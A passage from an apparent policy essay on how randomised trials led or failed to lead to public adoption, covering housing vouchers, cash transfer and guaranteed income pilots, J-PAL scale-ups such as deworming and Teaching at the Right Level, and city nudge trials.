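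HUD has since cut the trial short. An official at the regional government for Minneapolis and St Paul told its housing committee that enrolment and data collection would end on June 30, 2026, almost two years early (Pereira-Webb 2025, *Community Choice Demonstration Update*). Services will continue until October 2028. The trial was meant to enrol about 15,000 families, but the sites had enrolled 3,187 by August 2024. At that year's pace, they would have reached about 6,400 by the new deadline.

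Some follow-up may continue beyond the deadline. In May 2026 HUD asked for public comment on continuing to collect data for the evaluation, including assessments of children's health, according to Govly's *HUD Seeks Public Comment on Community Choice Demonstration Evaluation Information Collection* (2026). HUD had planned a comprehensive final report for 2031, but its *Evaluation of the Community Choice Demonstration* now gives the date as 2028. It also listed an interim report for early 2026, which does not appear to have come out by early December. A child who joined the trial in 2022 at age eight will be 14 in 2028.

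### When the main outcome takes twenty years

The early conclusion that Moving to Opportunity did not raise earnings was correct for adults, but it was a mistake to extend it to children, whose earnings nobody could yet observe. People could make the same mistake with other housing programmes. *New Research Analyzes HOPE VI Program and the Impact of Neighborhood Revitalization* (Molinari, 2026) describes a study of a federal programme that rebuilt run-down public housing. Adults did not gain economically from that programme either, but the researchers concluded that such rebuilding could increase economic mobility.

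Funders can't wait twenty years before every decision, and supporters could excuse any failure by saying the programme may work later. Moving to Opportunity's late result is credible because HUD had kept records of who won the lottery, which let researchers find the families again and compare the original groups, and because the researchers said in advance which children should benefit and why. If a programme's supporters can't say who should benefit and by when, an early null result should count heavily against it.

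Foundations also helped to widen the 2011 study, and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation was among the funders of the 2016 study. Following up an old public trial is a modest kind of philanthropy, but here it changed the conclusion about a policy the government had already paid for.

When an outcome takes years to appear, researchers usually measure an earlier step that should lead to it. The Seattle researchers counted moves and relied on other evidence that good neighbourhoods raise children's earnings. They estimate that moving at birth and staying raises a child's lifetime household income by $212,000, or 8.3%. That figure assumes neighbourhoods will keep having the same effect as more voucher families arrive, which Bergman and colleagues say may not be true. Researchers won't be able to check the estimate directly for many years, since a child who was three in 2018 will turn 25 in 2040.

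### Adding a step to an existing programme

The Seattle pilot was easier for government to adopt than the rule tested in the 1990s, which restricted vouchers to low-poverty areas. That rule would take choices away from families, and more than half of those offered such a voucher in the trial did not use it. The Seattle team kept the existing voucher rules and helped families search for homes. The national voucher programme already had a budget, local agencies and about 2.4 million families, so HUD could fund coaches at agencies that were already issuing vouchers. Studies of larger sets of trials also find that governments adopt changes to existing procedures more often than new procedures.

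One case is weak evidence for a general rule, and adoption here is still incomplete. Congress funded the service as a trial, not as a standard part of the voucher programme. About 910,000 voucher families have children, and offering the service to all of them at the trial's cost per family would take about $4.9 billion, nearly a hundred times what Congress provided for the trial. That estimate excludes any increase in rent subsidies.

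## Cash transfer trials and the public programmes that came of them

A cash transfer lets a family decide what to spend it on, unlike a housing voucher, which can only pay rent. Some transfers have conditions, such as keeping children in school, and others are unconditional. Americans usually call regular, unconditional payments to a chosen group a guaranteed income. Donors have paid for many trials of both kinds, but the most widely copied programme grew out of a government's trial of its own policy.

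### Progresa and GiveDirectly

Progresa, which Mexico launched in 1997, paid poor rural mothers if their children attended school and the family went for health checks. The government could not reach every village at once, so it held a lottery among 506 of them. In 1998 families in 320 villages began to receive money, and families in the other 186 waited until around the end of 1999. Schultz (2004) found in *School Subsidies for the Poor* that enrolment rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Most young children were already in school, so the gain came mainly at the age when children dropped out. Among girls who had just finished primary school, the gain was almost 15 points.

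Santiago Levy, the deputy finance minister who helped design Progresa, wanted an outside evaluation partly because Mexican presidents tended to scrap their predecessors' social programmes. In 2000 the ruling party lost the presidency for the first time in 71 years. The new government kept Progresa, renamed it and extended it to the cities, and within a few years it reached about five million families. By 2014 more than 60 countries had conditional transfers, according to the World Bank. Despite the evidence in its favour, President López Obrador ended the Mexican programme in 2019 and replaced it with scholarships.

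GiveDirectly, an American charity, sends unconditional cash to poor households by mobile phone. *The Short-Term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor* (Haushofer and Shapiro, 2016) found that in an early Kenyan trial, begun in 2011, recipients' monthly spending rose by about a fifth, but they did not spend more on alcohol or tobacco. A later trial across 653 villages gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 households. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found that neighbours who received nothing also gained, and that prices barely rose. In the French job placement trial, by contrast, some people's gains came at the expense of others nearby.

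Kenya's government did not take over these payments. It already had a cash programme for households looking after orphans, piloted with UNICEF from 2004, before GiveDirectly existed. The trials had more influence on foreign aid. The US Agency for International Development paid for a trial in Rwanda comparing a nutrition programme with GiveDirectly's cash, and in 2024 it published a policy paper in favour of using cash more often. The US government closed the agency the following year.

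### Opportunity NYC and Stockton

Mayor Michael Bloomberg brought the Mexican idea to New York in 2007 as Opportunity NYC. His own charity, the Rockefeller Foundation and other donors paid for it, so the city risked little tax money. A lottery split about 4,800 poor families into two equal groups, one of which could earn rewards for school attendance, exam passes, medical check-ups and full-time work.

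MDRC, a non-profit research organisation, found that the payments cut the families' poverty rate by about 11 percentage points while they lasted. Younger pupils' test scores did not improve, and the gain in income faded after the money stopped. The city let the programme end after three years. Officials had tried an uncertain policy with private money, seen that it did not bring the changes they had hoped for, and declined to put it in the budget, which is close to what Rob Reich thinks foundations should make possible. A city that cared most about reducing hardship might have judged the same results more favourably.

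In Stockton, California, a trial paying residents $500 a month began in February 2019 with money from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income. After a year, the share of recipients in full-time work had risen from 28% to 40%, compared with 32% to 37% in the control group. The result attracted wide publicity, but Michael Tubbs, the mayor who had championed the trial, had by then lost his bid for re-election, and Stockton did not continue the payments. Tubbs had also founded Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, which helped other cities to start pilots. When Congress sent pandemic relief to local governments in 2021, many spent part of it on similar pilots. The Stockton trial therefore led mostly to more pilots, many of them publicly funded.

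### A hundred and twenty-two pilots

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 American pilots that started between 2017 and 2025 and together paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 52 had published results for individuals. Of those, 35 were randomised trials, and 30 of the trials reported employment results. Corinth and Mayhew, who work at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concentrated on employment because the main worry about guaranteed income is that people will work less.

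The average effect on employment was a rise of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 trials but a fall of 3.2 points in the four trials with at least 500 recipients, so supporters and opponents of guaranteed income could each quote a correct figure from the same table.

Part of the gap comes from small samples. A typical trial had about 150 recipients and 175 people in the control group. If about half of each group would be working anyway, the employment rates have to differ by roughly 11 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A trial of that size will usually miss a real loss of three or four points, and it can easily show a gain that isn't there. The 30 results ranged from a loss of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a gain of 20 points in Denver. Chance could easily account for Stockton's employment gain at the end of its payments, which Corinth and Mayhew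 put at 7 points.

Errors like these fall on both sides, so they should largely cancel out over many trials, but 26 small trials are too few. Their average gain is about 1.4 points, with a margin of error of more than three points either way, so the true figure could be a small loss. A simple average also counts a trial with 100 recipients as heavily as one with 3,202. Weighting the 30 trials by number of recipients turns the average gain of 0.8 points into a loss of about 0.4.

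Attrition, the loss of participants before the final survey, can also bias a trial's results. Among the 26 trials for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it, the average loss was 37%. Suppose a trial has 200 recipients and 200 people in its control group, and half of each group is working at the end, so the money had no effect. Recipients have a reason to stay in touch, and 140 of them answer the survey, 70 of whom are working. The control group has less reason to reply, and people with jobs are busier, so 50 of its 100 workers answer, along with 62 of its 100 people without work. With 37% of participants lost, the survey shows employment of 50% among recipients and 45% in the control group, a false gain of five points.

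The error can also go the other way. If the control group's missing members are mostly people who lost a job and then a home or a phone, the payments will seem to have discouraged work. Enrolling more people doesn't correct this, because a larger survey with the same pattern of missing answers gives the same wrong result with more apparent certainty. The four large trials differed a good deal on this point.

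| Trial | Recipients | Monthly payment | Length | Follow-up | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 | 12 months | Lost 55% of the sample | −4 points |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $200 to $400 | 9 months | About 96% of recipients answered | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas | 1,000 | $1,000 | 3 years | Little or no loss | −4.1 points |
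| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | $300 to $720 | 2 years | About half of recipients answered | −5 points |

Of the two large trials that kept track of their recipients, OpenResearch's found a loss of about four points and Chelsea's found no change. Payment size helps explain the difference, since a Chelsea household received about $2,700 in total and an OpenResearch participant $36,000. People are more likely to cut back on work when payments are large and last for years. The large-trial average of −3.2 points is therefore the better guide to generous payments, but it rests on four trials, two of which got no follow-up data from about half their participants.

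### What OpenResearch found

The OpenResearch study is the most informative of the American trials because it was large and its researchers combined surveys with official records, so they did not depend on participants to keep replying. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, helped fund it. In 2016 he argued that the country might need a basic income as technology displaced workers, and that someone should test the idea on a small scale first. The trial began in late 2020 and gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income adults for three years, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000.

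Work and earnings rose steeply in both groups as the economy recovered from the pandemic, but a little less for recipients of the $1,000. Recipients spent at least $300 a month more, mostly on food, rent and cars. Their spending on alcohol, tobacco, marijuana and gambling rose by $13 a month. The money did not significantly increase education or the number of new businesses, and it had few effects on health. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, notes that recipients had saved between $800 and $2,000 more than the control group, with no clear change in their net worth.

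Landry works at the Jain Family Institute, a New York research organisation that supports guaranteed income and whose staff evaluated one of the pilots. His reading of the evidence on work is milder than Corinth and Mayhew's. He kept only four trials that met his standards for sample size, balanced attrition and an analysis plan written in advance. Three are in the table above, and the fourth is Baby's First Years, which gave new mothers $333 a month. He left out BIG:LEAP. He pooled the trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and estimated that about one in every hundred people given cash would stop working and that average hours would fall by about half an hour a week.

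The two readings agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both find a fairly small negative effect on work, so neither supports the hope that cash helps people into jobs on average. Landry thinks advocates were wrong to promise more than relief from hardship. Both papers also warn that a temporary payment to a few people can't establish what a permanent national one would do. Corinth and Mayhew add that the results might not apply to an economy already transformed by AI, which is the future Altman had in mind.

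The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (August 2026) also defends the pilots, counting more than 250 of them under a broader definition. It argues that many results were disappointing because they measured savings or earnings years later, whereas cash does the most good at moments of upheaval such as a birth, an eviction or release from prison. Some of its evidence is strong. In Philadelphia, a lottery among families waiting for housing help gave 301 of them a monthly cash subsidy. Two years later, about 3% of those families had been homeless, compared with 7% of the control group.

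Other examples in the report are much weaker. It cites a fall in homelessness from 13% to 1% among young people in New York who received cash after leaving foster care. That figure compares the same people before and after, and according to an endnote, a city study of official records found similarly low shelter use among recipients and a control group. A larger problem is that the campaign picked out moments of transition after seeing which results looked best. Before reopening the Moving to Opportunity data, by contrast, Chetty and colleagues had predicted that young children would benefit most. The claim about transitions is plausible, but it needs trials designed to test it.

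### Rx Kids

Michigan has gone furthest in publicly funding such a programme. Rx Kids, which the paediatrician Mona Hanna started in Flint in January 2024, gives every expectant mother $1,500 during pregnancy and then $500 a month for up to a year after the birth, whatever her income. The Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, which also helped fund the matched savings experiment, pledged up to $15 million. The state put in $16.5 million of federal welfare money for the Flint pilot in the 2024 budget year and $20 million the year after, before anyone could have known how the payments affected babies.

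Results from Rx Kids in Flint were encouraging. The Economic Security Project reports that premature births fell by 18% and admissions to newborn intensive care by 29%. According to programme officials cited in *Study credits Rx Kids with deep reduction in neonatal mortality in Flint* (Carmody, 2026), babies in the city had for years been more than twice as likely to die in their first month as babies elsewhere in Michigan, and that gap effectively closed in 2025. But because Rx Kids offered the money to everyone rather than by lottery, researchers had to compare Flint with its own past and with other places. Flint also has only about a thousand births a year, so a handful of deaths can greatly change its neonatal death rate.

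In October 2025 legislators approved another $20 million in welfare money and a one-off $250 million from a public health fund, to last three years (Bridge Michigan's *Michigan cash aid program for moms and babies gets $270 million*). At the full $7,500 per family, $250 million would pay for about 33,000 babies, roughly one in nine of those born in the state over that time. In December, Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee cancelled $18.5 million that the state had already approved for the programme (WXYZ's *Michigan's Rx Kids program faces uncertain future after $18.5M budget cut*). In February 2026 the governor, Gretchen Whitmer, proposed a further $20 million. Matt Hall, the Republican speaker of the House, objected that mothers could spend the money on "drugs and alcohol instead of formula" (ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan lawmakers clash over future of Rx Kids cash assistance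 program* (2026)).

That summer the final budget dropped the $20 million for Rx Kids and divided it among five other programmes. Hall told Bridge Michigan that Rx Kids could not use any of it, while Hanna insisted that the programme could still claim for mothers on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The $250 million remains, but Rx Kids has used little of it. By June 2026 the programme had spent $10.8 million of state-approved money, of which only about $236,000 came from the public health fund, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan budget removes dedicated $20M Rx Kids appropriation*. By July its payments to families had reached $48.8 million. Unless the state is very slow to reimburse, private donors have still been paying for most of Rx Kids as it has spread to more than 60 communities.

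### Cook County and the states that banned cash programmes

Cook County, which includes Chicago, has the best claim to have made a guaranteed income permanent. Its pilot was publicly funded from the start, using $42 million of federal pandemic relief to pay 3,250 households $500 a month for two years, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Cook County continues guaranteed income program in 2026 budget*. In November 2025 the county board put $7.5 million of county money into the next year's budget. A year later it raised the sum to $12.5 million, according to Tramil and Hobbs's *Cook County made history on guaranteed income* (2026). At $500 a month, that would cover only about 2,100 households for a year, and the board has to approve the funding again every year.

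Cook County's published early findings were answers from recipients, 75% of whom said they felt more financially secure. People who have just received $12,000 would probably feel that way, and the answers don't show how similar families fared without the money. The city of Chicago's programme was also paid for largely from federal relief. The mayor ended it to help close a gap in the 2025 budget, according to The TRiiBE, a Chicago news outlet.

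Some states have barred local governments from running guaranteed income programmes. Arkansas did so in 2023, and South Dakota, Idaho and Iowa followed, according to Capital & Main, which identifies the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group in Florida, as the leader of the campaign for bans. Kansas has since joined them, and legislators in at least three more states were pursuing bans in the spring of 2026 (Local Solutions Support Center's *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026)). The governors of Wisconsin and Arizona vetoed bans. The Texas Supreme Court halted Harris County's payments in 2024 while it considered whether the county could legally make them, according to Route Fifty's *States take aim at local basic income programs* (2024).

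Michigan Public's *After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty* (2024) points out that some of the states with bans had no programmes to ban, so disappointing local results can't have been the reason. Idaho's law shows that legislators objected to payments with no work requirement. It forbids counties and cities to make regular, unconditional payments without the state's permission, but exempts payments that require people to work, train or look for a job (Idaho Legislature's *Preemption of Guaranteed Income Programs*). The law covers only plans that a government funds or runs, so a foundation could still pay for a pilot in Boise, but the city could not take it over without that permission.

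### Why some programmes found public money

The strength of the evidence does not explain which programmes governments adopted. The OpenResearch trial was the best of the American trials, but no government has built a programme on it. Michigan put money into Rx Kids before it had results, and Cook County went ahead because a pilot had been popular. Evidence has not settled the objections either. More than a year after OpenResearch and two other trials had found little or no sign that recipients spent the money on drugs and alcohol, Hall raised that fear.

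Access to an existing budget seems to have mattered more. Rx Kids could draw on federal welfare money because many of its mothers already qualified for Medicaid. Cook County commissioned its own pilot and hired GiveDirectly to run it. Mexico's finance ministry designed Progresa and could pay for it by cutting food subsidies. OpenResearch had no public agency waiting to continue its payments, and Stockton's trial depended on donors and one mayor. But an official sponsor was not enough in New York, where the mayor's anti-poverty office launched Opportunity NYC and the city still did not continue it.

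Rx Kids also served people most voters want to help. That won it Republican votes in a divided legislature in 2025 but did not prevent later cuts, because critics objected that the money came without an income test or limits on its use. Progresa's school and health conditions gave Mexican politicians an answer to that objection. Too few programmes have been adopted to separate the effect of conditions from that of a secure budget or a sympathetic government.

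Michigan could produce better evidence before its public health money runs out. Communities have joined Rx Kids at different times, so researchers can compare births in places that started early with those in places still waiting. The comparison would be stronger if the state chose the next communities by lottery, as Mexico did with its villages.

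## J-PAL scale-ups and what the count of people reached means

J-PAL, the research network behind the trial of rice cards in Indonesia, publishes a count of the people its work has reached, now more than 850 million. The count doesn't show how many of them are better off because of a trial, because it combines very different programmes, and nobody knows how well some of those programmes worked once governments ran them.

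The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) has its head office at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers in its network have run more than 2,500 evaluations in 124 countries since 2003, according to J-PAL's *By the Numbers*. Usually a charity or government agency delivers the service, while the researchers handle the random assignment and measure the results.

### Who pays for a scale-up

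Research grants, aid agencies and foundations pay for most of the trials. J-PAL raises separate money from philanthropies such as Co-Impact and Community Jameel to help governments take up the results. J-PAL's *Innovation in Government Initiative (IGI) Request for Proposals Overview* (2026) lists grants of up to $75,000 for adapting a measure to a new place, $100,000 to $200,000 for piloting it with a government, and up to $300,000 for helping to expand it. The measure must already have worked in a randomised trial, and a government must have asked for help with it.

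The grants buy expertise, such as training, monitoring systems and staff who work inside a ministry. They can't pay to run a programme after its pilot, so the government or another donor has to cover that cost, and J-PAL strongly prefers governments to contribute from the start. These rules would have excluded OpenResearch's cash trial, which had no government partner.

J-PAL expected to award only $500,000 to $1 million in the whole 2026 round, while its *From Pilot to Policy* sets a goal of reaching another 500 million people in ten years. The plan depends on governments' much larger budgets. A scale-up can also be cheap for the government. The Indian state of Odisha put a little over $1.1 million into a school course on gender attitudes that reached 2.8 million pupils, according to J-PAL's *Policy and Scale Engagement*. That is about 40 cents per pupil.

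### From 400 million to 850 million

J-PAL used to count people reached fairly strictly. *Moving from evidence to policy change* gave a total of more than 400 million and explained the rule behind it. A programme qualified only if J-PAL's researchers had tested it in a randomised trial and found it effective, and the result had led to a decision to expand it. J-PAL then counted the people the programme reached after the trial ended. It left out influence that was hard to quantify, such as aid agencies' decision to stop charging poor families for malaria bed nets.

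By 2024 J-PAL was counting people reached by programmes and policies "informed by" its researchers' evaluations. It put the total at 600 million, and its account of 2025 gives 850 million. This wording can cover a new programme that a government designed using lessons from earlier trials, even if nobody tested the programme itself. J-PAL's examples of influence include a Chilean cash payment during the Covid pandemic that its researchers helped to design, and a Facebook campaign of Covid messages that reached more than 35 million people. They also include a market in pollution permits in the Indian state of Gujarat, credited with reaching 15 million people, presumably those who breathe the air it affects. J-PAL doesn't break down the 850 million in its account of 2025, so it is unclear how many come from cases like these.

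A few programmes already accounted for most of the total in about 2016. Floretta's J-PAL slides from around then, *Using Evidence from Randomized Evaluations for Decision-Making and Policy Change*, attribute 195 million of the 202 million people reached to deworming, the Indonesian cards and Teaching at the Right Level.

| Programme | People reached, about 2016 | Later J-PAL figure |
|---|---|---|
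| School deworming | 95 million | 280 million children in 2019 |
| Indonesian social assistance cards | 66 million | 65 million |
| Teaching at the Right Level | 34 million | 60 million |
| Indonesian community grants | 6 million | 4.9 million |
| Chlorine dispensers | 0.5 million | 4 million |
| Graduation | Not listed | More than 3 million households |

Critics have noted that J-PAL's website once listed only nine scale-ups or cases of policy influence, against 489 completed trials. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer (2016) replied in *The Influence of Randomized Controlled Trials on Development Economics Research* that the list was never complete and that many of the trials were recent. They added that some of the most useful trials found that popular schemes such as microcredit achieved less than people believed, and such findings don't lead to scale-ups. They also compared trials to other research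 and development, where a few large successes can justify the whole investment. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo co-founded J-PAL, so they have an interest in this argument. It is a good one, but it depends heavily on the size of the benefit from those few successes.

Neither count measures benefit, which is the number of people a programme reaches multiplied by the average gain to each, compared with what would have happened without it. A child who swallows a deworming pill and a family that gets livestock and two years of coaching each add to the count, although the family receives far more. The count also includes people who gained nothing and people whom a government would have reached anyway. But it has probably missed some of the biggest effects. J-PAL's *When do innovation and evidence change lives?* suggests that the evidence against charging for bed nets has directly affected more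 lives than any programme J-PAL tested, yet the 2016 breakdown gave no figure for it.

### Deworming

Intestinal worms are common among children in poor countries, and the pills that kill them cost much less than testing each child, so schools can treat everyone on the same day. In the late 1990s, a charity in western Kenya gave out the pills in 75 primary schools, starting in some schools earlier than in others. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer compared the early schools with those still waiting. They found that the pills reduced infections and improved attendance among both treated children and untreated children living nearby, but did not improve test scores.

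J-PAL's *Primary School Deworming in Kenya* puts the cost of deworming at $2.92 for each additional year of school attendance, including the gains to untreated children. J-PAL's comparison with other programmes uses more cautious cost assumptions and gives about 12 additional years per $100, or roughly $8.40 each. Even at $8.40, deworming was the cheapest way to increase schooling among the programmes J-PAL compared.

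In 2015 an independent team re-analysed the Kenyan data and found several errors. Correcting them removed much of the estimated benefit to pupils at neighbouring schools. The team still found some evidence of better attendance among treated pupils, but thought the trial's design left a high risk of bias. The original researchers replied in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* that all their main findings had survived the corrections.

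A 2015 review of other trials by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, found that repeated deworming had little or no effect on average weight or haemoglobin, a measure of anaemia, across ten trials with more than 38,000 participants. Supporters answer that most of the children in such trials had no worms. If one child in five is infected and treatment adds a kilogram to each infected child's weight, the average gain is only 200 grams, which a trial could easily miss. The count of people reached likewise includes children who take a pill but have no worms to treat.

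Several public bodies, including the World Bank and two US government research agencies, supported the Kenyan studies, as did the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell and another private funder, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, later helped pay for the expansion, according to J-PAL. Kenya's national programme began in 2009. In 2010 J-PAL held a conference with the Indian state of Bihar, which treated 17 million children the next year, according to IPA's *School-Based Deworming*. India began a national programme in 2015 and treated 179 million children in 2016, with technical help funded by the US Agency for International Development.

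Since 2013 GiveWell has given about $10 million to Evidence Action, a non-profit that helps Indian states buy pills on time, train teachers and find the schools they missed. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reports that, in the states that could be compared, the share of children treated rose from about 55% before the help began to about 80% three years later, according to government data. The help therefore accounts for at most 25 of every 80 children treated, and GiveWell thinks some of that rise would have happened anyway. GiveWell had not paid for surveys before the help began, and Evidence Action's later surveys often disagreed with the government's figures.

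The evidence on worm infections also conflicts. Surveys that Evidence Action supported found large falls in infection, whereas a government agency's surveys found much smaller ones. GiveWell could not explain the difference but concluded that it would make the grants again. Its best estimate of their value was eight times its benchmark, slightly below the ten times it now requires, with a plausible range of two to 16 times. In Kenya, Mwandawiro, Okoyo and colleagues (2019), in *Results of a national school-based deworming programme on soil-transmitted helminths infections*, tracked infections during the national programme from 2012 to 2017. Surveys like these can show whether the pills are reaching children and whether infections are falling, but not whether children spend more time in school, the result that made deworming famous.

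Evidence Action expects every Indian state to run its programme without help by March 2027, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Evidence Action*. In 2023, GiveWell estimated a 40% chance that Bihar and Uttar Pradesh would still need its money after 2027.

### Teaching at the Right Level

In many Indian schools, teachers follow the textbook for the grade while most of the class can't read it. The charity Pratham instead groups children by what they can already do and teaches them from there. Early trials in Mumbai and Vadodara, with classes taught by young local women, produced clear gains. Volunteer-run reading classes in Uttar Pradesh villages helped the children who came, but few did. To reach most children, Pratham needed to get the method into government schools.

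The first attempts failed, according to a paper by Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues on the move from proof of concept to policy. From 2008, government teachers in Bihar and Uttarakhand received Pratham's materials, and some also received training, but their pupils learned no more than other pupils. Bihar's teachers had the skill to use the method, since they got good results with it at a summer camp, when they had no textbook to finish. During the school year, though, most of them went back to the official syllabus.

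Pratham and the researchers then tried two changes. In Haryana, the state set aside an extra hour each day for the method, regrouped pupils by level for that hour, and trained local supervisors to visit schools and support the teachers. Reading scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil up about six places in a ranking of 100. In Uttar Pradesh, where the school system was weaker, Pratham's own staff and volunteers ran short, intensive teaching camps in government schools. Scores there rose by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, or roughly 25 places.

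The method worked inside government schools, but Pratham's staff had about four times the effect of government teachers. The two states differ, so not all of that gap comes from who was teaching. In Kenya, contract teachers also produced a gain under a charity that did not carry over to government. The Hewlett Foundation and the Haryana government were among the supporters of the Indian trials.

RISE Programme's *Not Drawn to Scale?* argues that many people misunderstand how trials influence policy. They imagine that researchers find something that works and a government then expands it. That may be how pills and chlorine spread, but most useful changes in education require teachers and officials to work differently. Pratham needed more than a decade of failed and revised versions of its approach.

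Zambia's government took a similar approach on a smaller scale. It piloted several versions of the method, while J-PAL checked attendance and whether teachers taught to the children's level. The government then began to extend the most suitable version to 1,800 schools, alongside a randomised trial. Co-Impact made a large grant to take the method to more African countries. Rukmini Banerji, Pratham's chief executive, said in Devex's *How big grants can pave the way to more investment* that a team able to show change might open the way for larger aid funding.

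J-PAL's figure of 60 million pupils covers India and Africa together. It doesn't separate children taught in daily classes with supervisors from those whose teachers received only a manual, although the trials found that this difference determines whether children learn anything.

### Indonesia's cards

Indonesia sold subsidised rice to poor households, but much of it went to other people, and village officials often charged too much. The government wanted to know whether telling households what they were entitled to would help. Working with J-PAL's researchers, it randomly chose 378 of 572 villages and mailed identification cards to eligible households there. Only some cards showed the official price. In some villages the government also put up lists of who was eligible, and in some it sent cards to only some of the eligible households.

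Households in the villages with cards received considerably more of the subsidy. They paid less for the rice when the price was on the card, and the cards worked better where everyone could see who was entitled to one. Posters alone were not enough. The government then sent cards showing the price, along with posters, across the country, reaching about 65 million people.

This was the simplest of the four scale-ups, largely because the government ran the pilot itself, as Mexico's had with Progresa. The trial also covered the kinds of villages and officials that the national scheme would involve. But a trial in three provinces doesn't prove that the cards worked as well everywhere.

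Indonesia did test the next reform at scale. When it replaced the rice with electronic vouchers that households could spend at private shops, it chose by lottery which of 105 districts would switch first. Targeted households in the districts that switched first received 46% more aid, and J-PAL credits the vouchers with reducing poverty. The lottery let the government measure a national reform about as well as researchers usually measure a pilot.

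### Graduation and the limits of administration

BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, found that some people were too poor to benefit from small loans, so it designed a package for them. The package usually consists of an animal or other asset to earn money from, training, a small regular payment for food, a savings account and visits from a coach. It is meant to let the family "graduate" from extreme poverty after about two years.

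The package is expensive and hard to deliver, so donors wanted strong evidence before they expanded it. The Ford Foundation and CGAP, a group of donors based at the World Bank, supported pilots in several countries. Researchers ran randomised trials in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Two years after receiving the asset, families were better off on all ten types of outcome the researchers measured, including income, food and mental health. A year later the gains remained on eight of the ten. The programme did not work in Honduras. The US Agency for International Development was among those that later paid for expansion, and J-PAL now counts more than three million households in 15 countries.

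J-PAL has also agreed with India's Ministry of Rural Development to support an expansion with the "potential to reach" more than 210 million people. That would be many times the number reached so far, and it would depend on the ministry's staff, whereas charities ran the programmes in the six-country trials.

Pasanen (2026), in *Administrative capacity, not technical design, is the main challenge for scale up*, examined four government-led programmes. Ethiopia, Senegal and Paraguay have expanded theirs, and Kenya is doing so. All four had some trouble with the design, especially the coaching, but administration was the larger and more persistent problem. Governments could often reuse the lists of poor households and the payment systems from their cash transfer programmes, but coaching and asset grants also need specialist staff, someone to follow each family's case, and several agencies working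 together.

In Ethiopia the programme runs in more than 80 cities and towns, some of which could not manage buying, hiring or monitoring well enough. The World Bank therefore withheld money from each place until it met certain criteria. This slowed growth in the number of people reached where officials were not ready.

Impact evaluations helped governments justify expanding the programmes, but Pasanen reports that reviews of how the programmes were running found the problems that needed fixing. The programmes in Senegal and Paraguay outlived changes of government because they had supporters in several parts of the administration and were part of the national plan against poverty. In 2024 Paraguay's new government formally adopted its own version of the programme without essential changes.

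Pasanen works for BRAC, which wants governments to adopt Graduation. Three of the four programmes in the study had already expanded, and places where the idea failed might have faced different obstacles, such as a lack of money or political interest. The study examined whether governments could deliver the programme, not whether families became less poor. Its findings are consistent with a framework from IPA (2026), which treats an organisation's capacity to deliver as a separate requirement from the programme's design and cost-effectiveness.

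### When a trial ends a programme

Evidence can also persuade a government to end a programme. To reduce absence among doctors and nurses at rural health centres, the Indian state of Karnataka installed machines that recorded their attendance by thumbprint. A randomised trial found that the machines did not improve doctors' attendance. Officials had the data but were unwilling to impose the penalties for absence. The state ended the scheme, and J-PAL says this saved taxpayers millions of dollars.

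The decision was less clear-cut than that suggests. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), by Dhaliwal and Hanna, who ran the trial, reported that attendance among medical staff as a whole rose by 15%, mostly among nurses and other workers, and that 26% fewer babies were born underweight. It also found that staff disliked the monitoring and that health centres with machines had more trouble recruiting. The state may have given up health gains to avoid a conflict with its own employees.

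France's government also dropped a plan to make firms judge job applicants on anonymous CVs, after a pilot in which anonymity made minority applicants less likely to be hired.

Stopping a programme adds nobody to a count of people reached, even if it saves money or prevents harm. A technology can be part of a stopped programme and still appear in such a count. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer included biometric monitoring among the innovations that had reached more than a million people, because India's national government had adopted it. They warned readers to judge for themselves how much each person had gained.

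## How often governments adopt what was tested, and why

An adoption rate is the share of a set of pilots that led to public adoption or reached a stated scale. Calculating it fairly requires a full list of pilots, including the failures, and a record of what happened after each one. J-PAL's incomplete list of scale-ups can't be used for this.

A full list of pilots also helps to explain why governments adopt some and not others. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in American cities. Half of the 20 that cities adopted had clearly positive results, but so did 43% of the 53 that they did not adopt. Studying only the adopted trials could therefore make good results seem more important to adoption than the full set suggests.

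### Seventy-three trials in thirty cities

The trials came from the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services. The office opened in 2015, partly to support What Works Cities, which Bloomberg Philanthropies had launched that year to help midsized American cities use evidence. City departments got free help designing and analysing their trials, and paid for their own staff time and postage. This made the trials close to privately funded pilots, backed by the same foundation that had guaranteed the Rikers Island loan.

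Each trial tested a nudge, a change in wording or presentation without changing the rules or payments. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the usual letter and others got a simpler one, and researchers compared how many had paid within three months. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

The unit handed over its records of every trial from 2015 to 2019. After removing trials that weren't comparable, such as those offering cash rewards, DellaVigna and colleagues had 73 trials, run by 67 departments in 30 cities. From March 2021 they spent a year contacting the departments, averaging four exchanges with each, and got an answer for every trial. They asked for the letter the city was now sending and compared it with the versions in the trial. They counted a trial as adopted if the city had used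 any of the tested nudges afterwards, even if it had since stopped.

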